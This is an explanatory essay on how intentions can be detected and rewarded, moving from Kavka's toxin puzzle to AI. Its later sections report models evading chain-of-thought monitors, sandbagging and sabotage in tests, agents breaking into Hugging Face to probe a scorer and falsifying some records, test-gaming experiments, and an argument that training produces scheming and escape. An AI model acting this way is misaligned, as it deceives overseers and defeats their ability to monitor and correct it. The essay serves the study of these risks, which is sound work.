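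This result depends on the overseer not knowing the policy. If it thinks every value of p is equally likely, seeing the program drink raises its estimate of p from ½ to ⅔, and seeing it refuse lowers the estimate to ⅓. Drinking then scores about 100 × ⅔ − 10 = 57 and refusing about 100 × ⅓ = 33, which still favours drinking. But if the overseer already knows p, it learns nothing new about the scanner's reading from the act. It scores drinking at 100p − 10 and refusing at 100p, so the program learns to refuse, as it did without an overseer.

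Even where the method works, it shifts the reward from intending to drink to drinking itself. The program learns to drink because the overseer rewards it for drinking, and Kavka's woman would gladly have drunk the toxin if she had been paid for drinking it.

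## How an intention can be detected

Paying an agent for an intention rather than an act requires a way to tell whether the agent has it. Kavka gives the billionaire a reliable brain scanner but does not say what it detects. It could detect a state the woman is in at midnight, or a disposition, meaning what she would do the next day under various conditions. Or it could predict whether she will drink the toxin.

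These three scanners would give different readings for Bratman's absent-minded cyclist. A scanner for present states would detect his intention to stop at the bookstore, a scanner for dispositions would detect his tendency to ride straight home, and a predictor would predict that he won't stop tonight. Kavka lets the woman change her mind once she has the money, so the billionaire can't be paying her simply because she is predicted to drink the toxin.

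One objection to the puzzle is that no such scanner could exist. If it works at midnight, the woman's decision the next afternoon must already be fixed. But the argument that she won't drink requires that decision to be still open, because she reconsiders the toxin after the money arrives. The story would then contradict itself and so prove nothing about rationality. On this view, the puzzle shows only that our intuitions about choice are inconsistent, much as Bertrand Russell's question to Gottlob Frege exposed an inconsistency in set theory.

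The objection works against a scanner that predicts the act, but not against one that detects a present state. Some people who decide in the evening to go running the next morning stay in bed. They did intend to run, and a scanner could have detected that intention without determining what they would do in the morning, because an earlier decision is only one influence on a later one. The other half of the objection is also doubtful, because the woman can make her choice by deliberating in the afternoon even if it is easy to predict. Kavka's argument relies on this, since the woman fails to form the intention because she foresees what she will decide.

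If the state at midnight is only loosely connected with drinking, the reply still has to explain what makes it an intention to drink rather than a wish or a rehearsed sentence. On Bratman's account, the role the state plays would make it an intention, so a detector could check whether the woman has cleared her diary for the next day and bought something for the nausea. This would be good evidence about most people, but someone who wanted the prize badly enough could do both without intending to drink.

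### Intention as a reason for choosing

Most formal definitions of intention start from an act and define what the agent intended by it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes the agent's situation with a causal model, a set of variables and equations for how some of them affect others. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each complete outcome. Roughly, she intends an outcome of her act if she would not have performed the act if it had made no difference to that outcome.

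In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. If Louis values only Rufus's death, the rough test correctly implies that he intends only that death. He would not have planted the bomb if it couldn't affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it couldn't affect Sibella. If each death is worth 50 to him, he would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella if it couldn't affect Rufus, and vice versa, so the rough test wrongly implies that he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test sets of outcomes. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if both deaths were going to happen anyway, but he would still have a reason if only one were, so he intends both.

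What an agent intends also depends on which alternative we compare with the act. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing her is worth 3, and the trouble of working subtracts 1, so the job is worth 7. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results, because he would give up the job only if he could have both without it (5 + 3 = 8, which is more than 7). Now suppose everyone expected him to take a different job, with the same pay and trouble, that would have pleased his parents. Pleasing them is worth 2 to him. If his girlfriend were going to be impressed anyway, he would prefer that job, since it would be worth 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9. So compared with the expected job, he took this one only to impress her.

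What counts as intended also depends on the model's variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a man diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, he intends only the collision, but if one variable covers both, he intends the death too. Terror Bomber's lawyer could likewise claim that the bomber only needed the children to seem dead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model, and so about what someone intended.

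Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revise this approach. On their definition, an agent intends an outcome if another choice would have been just as good for it had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. The full definition works as follows:

1. Take the policy π that the agent follows, and another policy π′ that it could have followed.
2. Choose some outcomes Y that π leads to, and the circumstances W in which it leads to them.
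3. Calculate the expected utility of π, using the agent's own beliefs about the world.
4. Calculate the expected utility of π′ on the assumption that, in circumstances W, the outcomes Y happen just as they would have under π.
5. Check whether the second figure is at least as high as the first: E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y guaranteed in W]. If it is, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer π.
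6. Check that no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would pass step 5. If none would, the agent intends the outcomes Y in circumstances W.

In their first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to him, the garage is worth 60 and his regret about the car costs him 5. Burning the garage is then worth 100 − 60 − 5 = 35, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, leaving it alone would be worth 100, so he intends to get the payment. If something else were going to destroy the car, leaving the garage alone would be worth −5, still less than 35, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. If the garage were going to catch fire by itself, he would get the same 35 without setting the fire, so he does intend the garage to burn, as a means of getting the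 payment.

The circumstances in step 2 matter when an outcome sometimes happens by itself. Ward and colleagues imagine a video app that is rewarded when its user keeps watching, and so recommends addictive videos. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which also counts as watching. On their definition, the app intends to keep the waking users watching, but it doesn't intend the sleepers to "watch", because they would have done so whatever it recommended. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible. If a sleeping user brings the highest reward, the app intends only the sleepers to watch, although it has no influence over them.

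Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention they define from an intention to do something in the future. Suppose a woman has adopted the policy of drinking the toxin, which is worth 90 to her. If the prize were guaranteed, refusing would be worth 100, so the definition correctly implies that she adopted the policy to get the prize, not to make herself ill. But someone still has to establish that she has adopted the policy, which is what the scanner was for.

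*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on the law to list twelve conditions that a definition of intent should meet. The agent must have had a choice, and must have foreseen that its action could cause the result. Intent depends on the agent's own view of the world when it acted. The result need not have been likely or have happened, since a short-sighted assassin who misses still intended to kill. Anyone who intends an end also intends the necessary means. Side effects that were almost certain count as "obliquely" intended, so a man who blows up a plane for the insurance obliquely intends to kill the passengers. Ward and colleagues' definition meets several of these conditions but leaves out side effects, because it covers only direct intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds side effects to definitions like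 Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, in a way that doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities.

Under two of Ashton's conditions, an agent intends a future result only if it is committed to acting and has already done something. Someone who plans to buy a lottery ticket but hasn't bought one doesn't yet intend to win. By this standard, the woman who lies in bed at midnight, resolved to drink, may not intend anything yet. Similarly, a person in the UK is guilty of an attempt only after doing something "more than merely preparatory", so the billionaire would be paying for a state of mind that the criminal law would not punish by itself.

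### Tests on learning agents and language models

Nobody can read an AI system's beliefs and utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of their definition of intention. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always does whatever is best once an outcome is guaranteed, and gives up its original policy whenever another becomes just as good.

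They first applied this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent carried on to the end. Guaranteeing the agent the coin didn't change its behaviour, so getting the coin wasn't enough to explain why it went there. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, collected the coin and stopped heading for the end, so by the behavioural test it had intended to get the coin.

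They then tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When they added to the prompt that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which is evidence that it intended its first answer to get him medical help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but it kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead.

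A third test gave a result that is not reliable evidence of intention. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it, which would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, or that it may have recognised them all along and the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. This is a general problem with testing language models through prompts, because a new sentence can change an answer for reasons unrelated to the outcome it mentions.

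Later experimenters have tried to control for this. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) requires an agent's action to change in a particular direction when a decisive fact changes, and to stay the same when an irrelevant cue changes. The experimenters fix the expected action in advance, hide it from the model and ignore its explanations when scoring it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which reports tests on the open models Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, separates several questions that a single test of behaviour does not distinguish. One is whether misleading the reader was a cause of the model's answer or only an effect of it. Another is whether the aim came from the model or from someone else's instructions. GPT-4's interest in bananas, for example, came from its prompt.

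### Why the same acts fit many intentions

An observer who sees only what an agent does can't work out its goals without assuming something about its beliefs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. To help her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

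Alice's choice of vegetables over ice cream reveals little about why she made it. Suppose she values the taste of vegetables at 0 and the taste of ice cream at 3, but thinks there is an 80% chance that vegetables will bring a health benefit worth 5. Vegetables are then worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 to her, so she chooses them. She would make the same choice if she thought the chance was 40% and valued the benefit at 10, since 0.4 × 10 is also 4. Infinitely many other pairs of beliefs and values would lead to the same choice, as would simply liking the taste of vegetables more.

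Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning rewards from human choices can treat a means as an end. In their main example, an agent has to pass through an unpleasant state, with a reward of −1, to reach one that gives a large reward M. After each success, it must wait a long time before it can try again. If the learned reward for the unpleasant state is even a twentieth of M, an agent that maximises the learned reward may stay there forever. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

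Varying the situation helps reveal Alice's intention. If the assistant offers her ice cream that is just as healthy, she will switch if she was eating vegetables for her health but not if she was eating them for the taste. To tell the two health-conscious Alices apart, the assistant could make the health benefit certain and offer a rival dish worth 7. The Alice who values the benefit at 5 would take the rival dish, and the one who values it at 10 would keep the vegetables.

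These tests work only if Alice believes what she hears. If she suspects the new ice cream isn't really healthy, she will stick with the vegetables and look like someone who enjoys them. Each test can also distinguish only between explanations the tester has thought of. Alice might be eating vegetables to impress a friend, which a tester would discover only by watching her eat alone. Ward and colleagues admit that it is infeasible to check every set of outcomes that might explain an agent's behaviour. The CoinRun test shows that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour, but it doesn't rule out the coin as one reason among several.

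More tests won't reveal an agent's intentions if the agent can recognise them as tests. Suppose a shopkeeper leaves a banknote on the floor to see whether his assistant is honest. If she suspects a test, she will hand the money in whether she is honest or only afraid of losing her job. Her motive would change what she does only if she were sure that nobody was checking, and a test she can recognise never puts her in that position.

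AI systems can sometimes recognise tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) discusses a study in which language models judged, with better than chance accuracy, whether transcripts came from an evaluation. The models were answering a direct question, which isn't the same as noticing a test while taking it. The paper argues that studies of AI "scheming" often credit models with beliefs and goals that the findings don't establish. In one of those studies, a model wrote favourable comments about a company's research on request and later didn't mention the request. The experimenters took this as spontaneous deception, although nobody had told the model what the comments were for.

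A lack of evidence for bad intentions is therefore hard to interpret, whether the observer is suspicious or sceptical. Positive evidence can be clearer. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, the most convincing evidence of an intention to deceive is catching someone acting against the beliefs they have asserted. This would show that a system misled someone on purpose, but not what the deception was for.

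### Self-reports, written reasoning and activations

Besides watching an agent, an observer can ask it what it intends, but an agent that wants a reward for an intention has a reason to say it has that intention. Sincere reports can also be wrong. A language model that says it has thought of a secret word, and later reveals it, may have chosen the word only when someone asked. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* includes a test of whether a hidden commitment existed before the model reported it. A detector that rewards intentions at midnight would need to pass the same test.

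Many language models now write out a chain of thought before they answer. This reasoning can be better evidence of an intention than an answer to a question, because it comes before the act and may help to produce it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests how much this reasoning affects the act. The experimenters interrupted agents' reasoning at 240 points, added a sentence, and made the agent choose a move immediately. Some of the added sentences asserted that the agent's second choice of move was correct. The table covers the 201 cases where the suggested move differed from the one the agent made when not interrupted.

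| Probability of the agent's preferred move before the added sentence | How often it switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

These results are good evidence that the written text influences what the agent does, but weaker evidence that it reveals the agent's motives. A single sentence the agent hadn't come up with itself was usually enough to redirect it, so at those points the agent seems not to have been settled on its move in the way an intention requires. Agents were harder to redirect when they were more confident, which tended to be later in their reasoning. The experiment also doesn't show whether the text left out anything that mattered to the decision.

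OpenAI has relied on its models' written reasoning, or chains of thought, to find misbehaviour. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, put their names to a 2025 paper that called this source of evidence valuable but "fragile". One reason for confidence in this evidence was OpenAI's finding that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out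 sabotage.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, so they show what the model can do, not how often it would do it unprompted. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and found it less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. Even so, the findings make innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence that a model doesn't intend to cheat, though a written statement that it is going to cheat is still good evidence that it does.

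The evidence may also get worse if models do more of their computation internally before producing a word. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, which can do this. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

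A model's activations, the numbers its network computes in producing each word, are the closest thing to what Kavka's scanner would examine. Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a particular pattern in these numbers. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes probes that detect the user's intention, not the model's, in the activations of six models. When someone shares a finished project, the probes can detect whether they want recognition or criticism. Three of the six models nevertheless offered criticism by default to people who wanted recognition.

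So activations can contain information that the model's behaviour doesn't reveal. But if a model can represent what a user wants without acting on it, it could also represent a plan without having adopted it, as a novelist does when writing about a murderer. To show that a model intends to carry out a plan that a probe finds, researchers would need evidence that the plan guides what the model does. A probe for a model's own intentions would also be hard to train, because experimenters would need examples where they already knew what the model intended. For users' wants, they can write the examples themselves, such as messages from users who want recognition.

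### A motive for the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and investigators had to infer the agents' intentions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the main motive seemed to be to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than the more obvious one of stealing the answers. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

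The evidence fits the counterfactual test well. The agents had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks before the attack, so if they had wanted only the answers, they would have had no reason to attack anyone. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they hadn't obtained properly. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to seek legitimate solutions either. They wrote in their messages and reasoning that they hoped records of other runs would show how the scorer judged them.

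The agents were wrong about what the scorer checked. An observer who assumed the agents knew what it checked would have found the attack pointless or guessed another motive, as in the problem of the two Alices. Wijk and colleagues could avoid this mistake because the agents had written down what they believed.

Some of the other evidence is less clear. Activity around Hugging Face dropped after the agents found nothing there to help them trick the scorer, as one would expect if this was their aim. But many of the agents' runs had also ended by then, including those of the main coordinators. An agent could also have joined the project without sharing its motive. Over 90% of the agents active on the shared message board at the time quickly joined in, and Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general tendency to help their peers. The agents also realised that the attack was unethical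 and outside their task.

The records were not entirely reliable. The agents had looked for ways to falsify them, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. However, the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, and one speculated that nobody was recording it. That makes the reasoning more credible as evidence of their motives, but agents that expected someone to read it might have written something else. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI could redact their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

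### How courts infer intent

Criminal courts face the same problem with people. They can't observe a defendant's intentions directly, so, as Ashton describes it, they infer the purpose of the act from the evidence. If a man of sound mind points a gun that he knows is loaded at someone's head and fires, he can hardly claim that he didn't mean to harm anyone.

Ashton builds this into a definition for algorithms. An agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, could recognise the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and either aimed at the result or had another option that was less likely to cause it. The last clause lets a court infer the aim from the act. It is much easier to apply than a test of what the agent would have done in other circumstances, but it seems too broad. Bob could have spared Alice's car by leaving his garage alone, so on a literal reading he directly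 intended to destroy the car. The clause would remove the distinction between aims and side effects that Ward and colleagues tried to define.

Judges and juries also rely on what they know about people in general. They can treat what an ordinary person would have realised in the defendant's position as evidence of what the defendant realised. Ashton points out that this works badly for algorithms, which come in many designs and may lack any particular piece of common sense. A court would need experts to say what such a system could be expected to know.

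The law sometimes has to establish a future-directed intention too. A trader commits "spoofing" by placing an order that he intends to cancel, to mislead the market about supply or demand. Another trader might place and cancel the same order because he changed his mind. Someone who signs a contract that he already intends to break may be liable for fraud, but if he decides to break it later, he is liable only for breach. Ayres and Klass, whose work on insincere promises Ashton discusses, complain that courts are too quick to infer from a broken contract that the person never meant to keep it. That is like inferring from the full vial that the woman could not have intended the night before to drink the toxin.

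When the trader is a program, it is unclear whose intention a court should look for. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about trades between algorithms at around 250 times the market price, the court considered what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software. It could do this because the program was deterministic, meaning it always responded to the same input in the same way. This approach is harder to apply to a system that has learned its behaviour. Ashton warns that if nobody can show that an algorithm has intentions, offences like spoofing may be impossible to prosecute when an algorithm commits them.

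The law doesn't always require intent. Under the American Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The court judges his conduct against that of a law-abiding person, so whether the risk was acceptable doesn't depend on his opinion. For negligence, it is enough that he should have been aware of the risk.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI systems don't have intentions as people do, and that the law should judge them by objective standards of conduct. Companies then couldn't escape liability just because nobody can prove what their software intended, and courts could apply the standards without a scanner or a theory of machine minds. But an objective standard can't distinguish between two systems that do the same thing, with the same foreseeable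 risks, for different purposes, so the penalty would again depend on what an agent does.

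## Rewarding AI systems for their reasons as well as their results

Most training rewards ignore an agent's purposes, as an objective legal standard does. When a company trains a language model on human feedback, the model writes an answer, and a second model, trained on people's judgements of earlier answers, scores the text. The score doesn't depend on why the first model wrote that answer. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. He argues that sufficiently powerful training on such a reward will produce an AI system that schemes, pretending to cooperate while looking for opportunities to escape control.

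### "Don't lie" and "don't get caught lying"

The argument has six steps:

1. Reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that get high scores from their reward function.
2. An agent can learn to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it and losing reward.
3. No overseer catches every violation, especially in borderline cases.
4. A behaviour-only reward therefore supports "follow the rules" only some of the time, but it always supports "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them".
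5. Over time, the agent's motivation settles on the second rule.
6. A capable agent will apply that rule to things it has never tried, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet to gather money and power.

In this example of steps 3 to 5, which uses invented numbers, a model receives questions it can't answer. It earns 0 for admitting this. A made-up answer earns 10 if the grader believes it and −10 if the grader catches it. The grader catches 90% of made-up answers.

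Never make up an answer: 0

Always make one up: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

Make one up only when the grader will believe it: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

At first, training would push the model towards honesty, because 0 is better than −8. But if the model learns which lies the grader will catch, its best policy is to tell only the lies the grader will miss. A harsher penalty wouldn't change this, because a model that does this is never penalized. A grader that caught 99% of lies would only reduce the advantage of this policy from 1 to 0.1.

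In support of step 6, Byrnes points out that a copy on the outside would help with almost any goal. It could buy computing power for a system whose goal is to win video games, or hire ghostwriters for one whose goal is to produce a great scientific paper. He admits that this isn't airtight, since training doesn't usually find the policy with the highest score. His claim is also only about what the system would do if it were confident of getting away with it, whether or not it ever gets the chance. He mainly has in mind a future kind of AI that learns as he thinks the human brain does, by planning with a model of the world. He extends the argument to language models only if reinforcement learning becomes the source of most of their abilities, rather than pretraining, in which they learn to predict text.

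One obvious remedy is to give the system fake opportunities to escape and penalise it whenever it takes one. In reply, Byrnes compares this system to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. If a riot left the guards dead and the front door open, nobody would expect him to wait for the police, because he has learned which attempts fail but still wants to leave. The comparison assumes part of what it is meant to show, because the prisoner wanted his freedom before anyone punished him, whereas a newly trained model may have no wish to escape. Byrnes would have to argue that the model acquired that wish through violations its overseers missed.

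Byrnes argues that an agent can learn "follow the rules" with an exception, even if training favours the simpler rule without one, because learning algorithms already handle exceptions. For example, a game-playing program can learn that touching Pac-Man's ghosts is bad except when they turn blue. Simplicity might decide between two rules that fit the agent's experience equally well, but here the rule with the exception fits better, because making the exception has earned the agent reward.

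Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training on human feedback, put most hope in a reward function that gets smarter along with the agent. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants could stop a system of similar ability from drifting very far, but since they wouldn't be perfect either, he thinks the system would still learn to avoid getting caught. Christiano's idea may be stronger than Byrnes allows. In the example above, the selective liar knew in advance which lies would work. Suppose instead that only a share s of the lies it chooses get past the grader. Each lie is then worth 10s − 10(1 − s) = 20s − 10 on average, so lying is worthwhile only if s is above ½. Harsher penalties now make a difference. If the penalty for getting caught is 1,000, s has to be above 99%. A grader that improves along with the model might keep s below that level, at least until the model becomes much more capable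 than its overseers.

Critics can also point out that companies have trained many language models on human feedback without producing any that want to launch coups. Byrnes replies that this kind of training adds little to a model's abilities and so doesn't test his argument. He is more worried about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, because models trained that way have often lied and cheated. In a more recent case, the Hugging Face attack, the agents seemed interested in how the scorer would judge them, as step 5 predicts. But they made little effort to disguise their reasoning, so the attack is weaker evidence for the patient concealment in step 6.

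### Rewards computed from thoughts

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes takes compassion as evidence that the brain's innate reward function responds to what people believe, as well as to what they see and do. A woman who hears that a friend on another continent is ill may feel distress at once, although nothing around her has changed, and she would feel the same if the report were false. If so, some part of the brain would have to read her thoughts and pass the result to the reward system, much as a researcher might read a network's activations.

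Byrnes thinks the drives behind morality, norm-following and self-image work similarly. In *Social drives 1*, he suggests describing each innate drive by imagining a list of all the thoughts and situations that trigger it in a person's life. If he is right, people already receive rewards that depend partly on their reasons. Someone who returns a lost wallet with nobody watching could get an inner reward for thinking of herself as honest. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions don't produce ruthless agents, though he says he doesn't yet know the general principle behind such functions.

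Rewarding an AI system's thoughts isn't always an improvement. Byrnes's standard example from machine learning is a reward for curiosity, which depends on how novel the agent finds what it observes. He thinks such a reward makes an AI system harder to align with human aims.

A more serious objection is that his argument against behaviour-only rewards seems to apply to any imperfect reward on thoughts. Suppose a detector catches the intention to deceive 90% of the time. The figures in the lying example stay the same, and a model that deceives only when the detector will miss the intention still gains 1. The model would then learn not to get caught intending to lie, rather than not to intend it. When a reader raised this, Byrnes partly agreed and said he hoped to explain why some rewards on thoughts might avoid the problem.

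His 2026 essay explains this by separating beliefs from desires. People can want something without expecting it, and vice versa. Byrnes holds that the brain stores the two in different places, and that it updates beliefs when predictions fail and desires in response to reward. A man who wants his wallet to be full of money doesn't come to expect it to be full, because he has looked inside. If the detector reads only beliefs and the reward changes only desires, the reward doesn't directly affect what the detector reads.

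A language model has no such separation built in, because training by reward can alter any part of the network, including the parts a detector examines. Optimising against a detector can teach the model to hide what the detector looks for. Byrnes therefore accepts the usual view that rewarding a language model for what researchers find in its activations is almost certainly a bad idea, unless their tools become good enough to detect every thought.

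Byrnes soon qualified his claim even for the brain-like design. In a note added in February 2026, he pointed out that the agent might happen on a deceptive plan that the detector misses. Nothing in the design would push the agent to create such a plan, but if one came up by chance, the reward would make the agent more likely to repeat it. This concedes much of the reader's objection, leaving only a difference in how easily the problem arises. Byrnes calls the approach only "not-obviously-doomed". He adds that the human version is unreliable too, since people's social instincts are less kind in practice than in theory.

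One response to the essay suggested building the separation into a language model by letting the reward update only the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether such parameters exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable. A reader replying to *We need a field of reward function design* raised a broader doubt. Optimising any single number hard enough may push a very capable system towards extreme solutions, however cleverly the designer chose the number. On that view, a reward for good intentions could be only one of several safeguards.

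### What a reward strengthens

One can study how an ordinary reward changes the learner instead of putting intentions into the reward function. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in his brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, perhaps including "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". If he had instead been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the same reward would strengthen that thought, and over time he might come to care about reward for its own sake.

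So the same reward for the same act could shape two learners differently if they acted for different reasons. Turner concludes that designers should think of a reward less as a statement of what they want and more as a tool for building habits of thought.

For a language model that writes out its reasoning, one can see part of this in the mathematics. Let x be the prompt, z the written reasoning and y the answer. The probability that the model produces both z and y is the probability of the reasoning times the probability of the answer given that reasoning, so

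log π(z, y | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(y | x, z).

REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method that left out a term in the toxin case, multiplies the reward by the slope of this whole expression. Even if the reward R(y) depends only on the answer, it multiplies both terms, so a high reward makes the reasoning more probable as well as the answer.

This claim is about the text a model produces. Turner originally went further and wrote that reward reinforces the computations inside the network that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim about policy-gradient methods. The update makes certain words more likely in certain situations, but the processing that later produces those words might differ from the processing that produced them the first time.

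Turner's view also weakens the first step of Byrnes's argument. Theorems that a learner will find the highest-scoring policy usually assume that it tries everything. The ratifiability theorem for value-based learners, for example, assumes that they keep exploring. Turner points out that a person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted, however rewarding it would be. Byrnes can answer that a model can't avoid small successful deceptions the way a person can avoid cocaine. There is no sharp line between flattering a user and misleading him, and overseers will mistakenly reward some deception before the model can avoid it.

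### Training only on honest answers

If Turner is right that rewards strengthen the reasoning behind an act, a model could learn to cheat from examples in which it never cheats. In 2025, researchers working with Turner, who had suggested the idea, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

They gave the model simple programming problems, each with a few tests for checking the solution. One of the tests was wrong. A model could pass it only by gaming the tests, that is, by adding a special case to its code that returns the wrong answer the test expects. The experiment went as follows:

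1. The researchers told the model to make sure it passed the tests, even if it had to special-case its solution, and said that it would otherwise get no reward. With this instruction, it gamed the tests 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and used another language model to pick out honest ones, which contained no special cases.
3. They checked the result by hand and removed two or three gamed solutions that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
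4. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests from the prompts and trained the model on the honest answers, including the reasoning that came before each one.
5. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind.

The researchers call step 4 *re-contextualization* because the model learns to give its answers in a different context from the one it wrote them in. In what they call standard training, they left the instruction in. They also repeated both kinds of training using only gamed answers.

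| Instruction to pass the tests | Answers used in training | Gaming by GPT-4o-mini afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | All honest | Fell |
| Deleted | All honest | Rose |
| Kept | All gamed | Slightly higher than in the row above |
| Deleted | All gamed | Highest |

The second row is surprising because every example ended in an honest solution, yet the model learned to cheat more. The reasoning in those examples may explain why. The model mentioned the tests in half of them, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that a test gave the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 as 20, considered adding a condition to work around this, and then wrote the function correctly. Most of the reasoning was less suspicious. When one of the researchers looked at ten random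 examples, seven seemed innocent and one was borderline.

The effect could also have come from *subliminal learning*, in which a model can pick up traits from text by a model with the same starting weights, even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. If this caused the whole effect, the examples shouldn't affect models with different starting weights. So the researchers trained three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. With the instruction deleted, gaming rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had both gamed the tests often before this training. In all the models, though, deleting the instruction led to more gaming than keeping it. Subliminal learning therefore can't explain the whole effect, though it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

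Why would the same examples make some models worse and others better? A reader of the results suggested that the training has two effects, since it teaches a model to think about gaming the tests and also to decide against it. Suppose a model thinks about gaming in 10% of its attempts and goes through with it in half of those, so that it games 5% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 30% and lowers the second to 30%. The model now games 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, although it resists the temptation more often than before. A model that started by thinking about gaming in 80% of attempts, and going through with it in half, would drop from 40% to the same 9%. (These figures are invented, but they fit the pattern.)

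The comparison with training on gamed answers is less striking than it looks, because when the researchers kept the instruction and trained the model on gamed answers, it was doing what the prompt asked. It may have learned mainly to follow instructions, which would limit how much it cheats when not told to.

Critics of Turner's view can accept all these results. They show that training on written reasoning about cheating makes a model cheat more, but not that a reward strengthens the hidden processing behind an answer. Removing the reasoning and training on the code alone would test the second claim. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but hadn't done it. They had also seen the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they thought it was almost certainly not why leading models game their tests today. Still, the experiment shows that an overseer who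 judges every result correctly can make a model's conduct worse by ignoring the model's reasoning.

### Changing the motive by changing the prompt

If deleting an instruction can cause a model to learn dishonesty from honest answers, adding one might make training on dishonest answers less harmful. An apprentice who watches a locksmith open a door at the owner's request learns a different lesson from one who watches a burglar open it in the same way. *Inoculation prompting* applies this idea to training. The developer adds a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, trains the model without changing the reward, and removes the prompt before anyone uses the model. Developers hope the model will learn to cheat only when asked, rather than to cheat in general.

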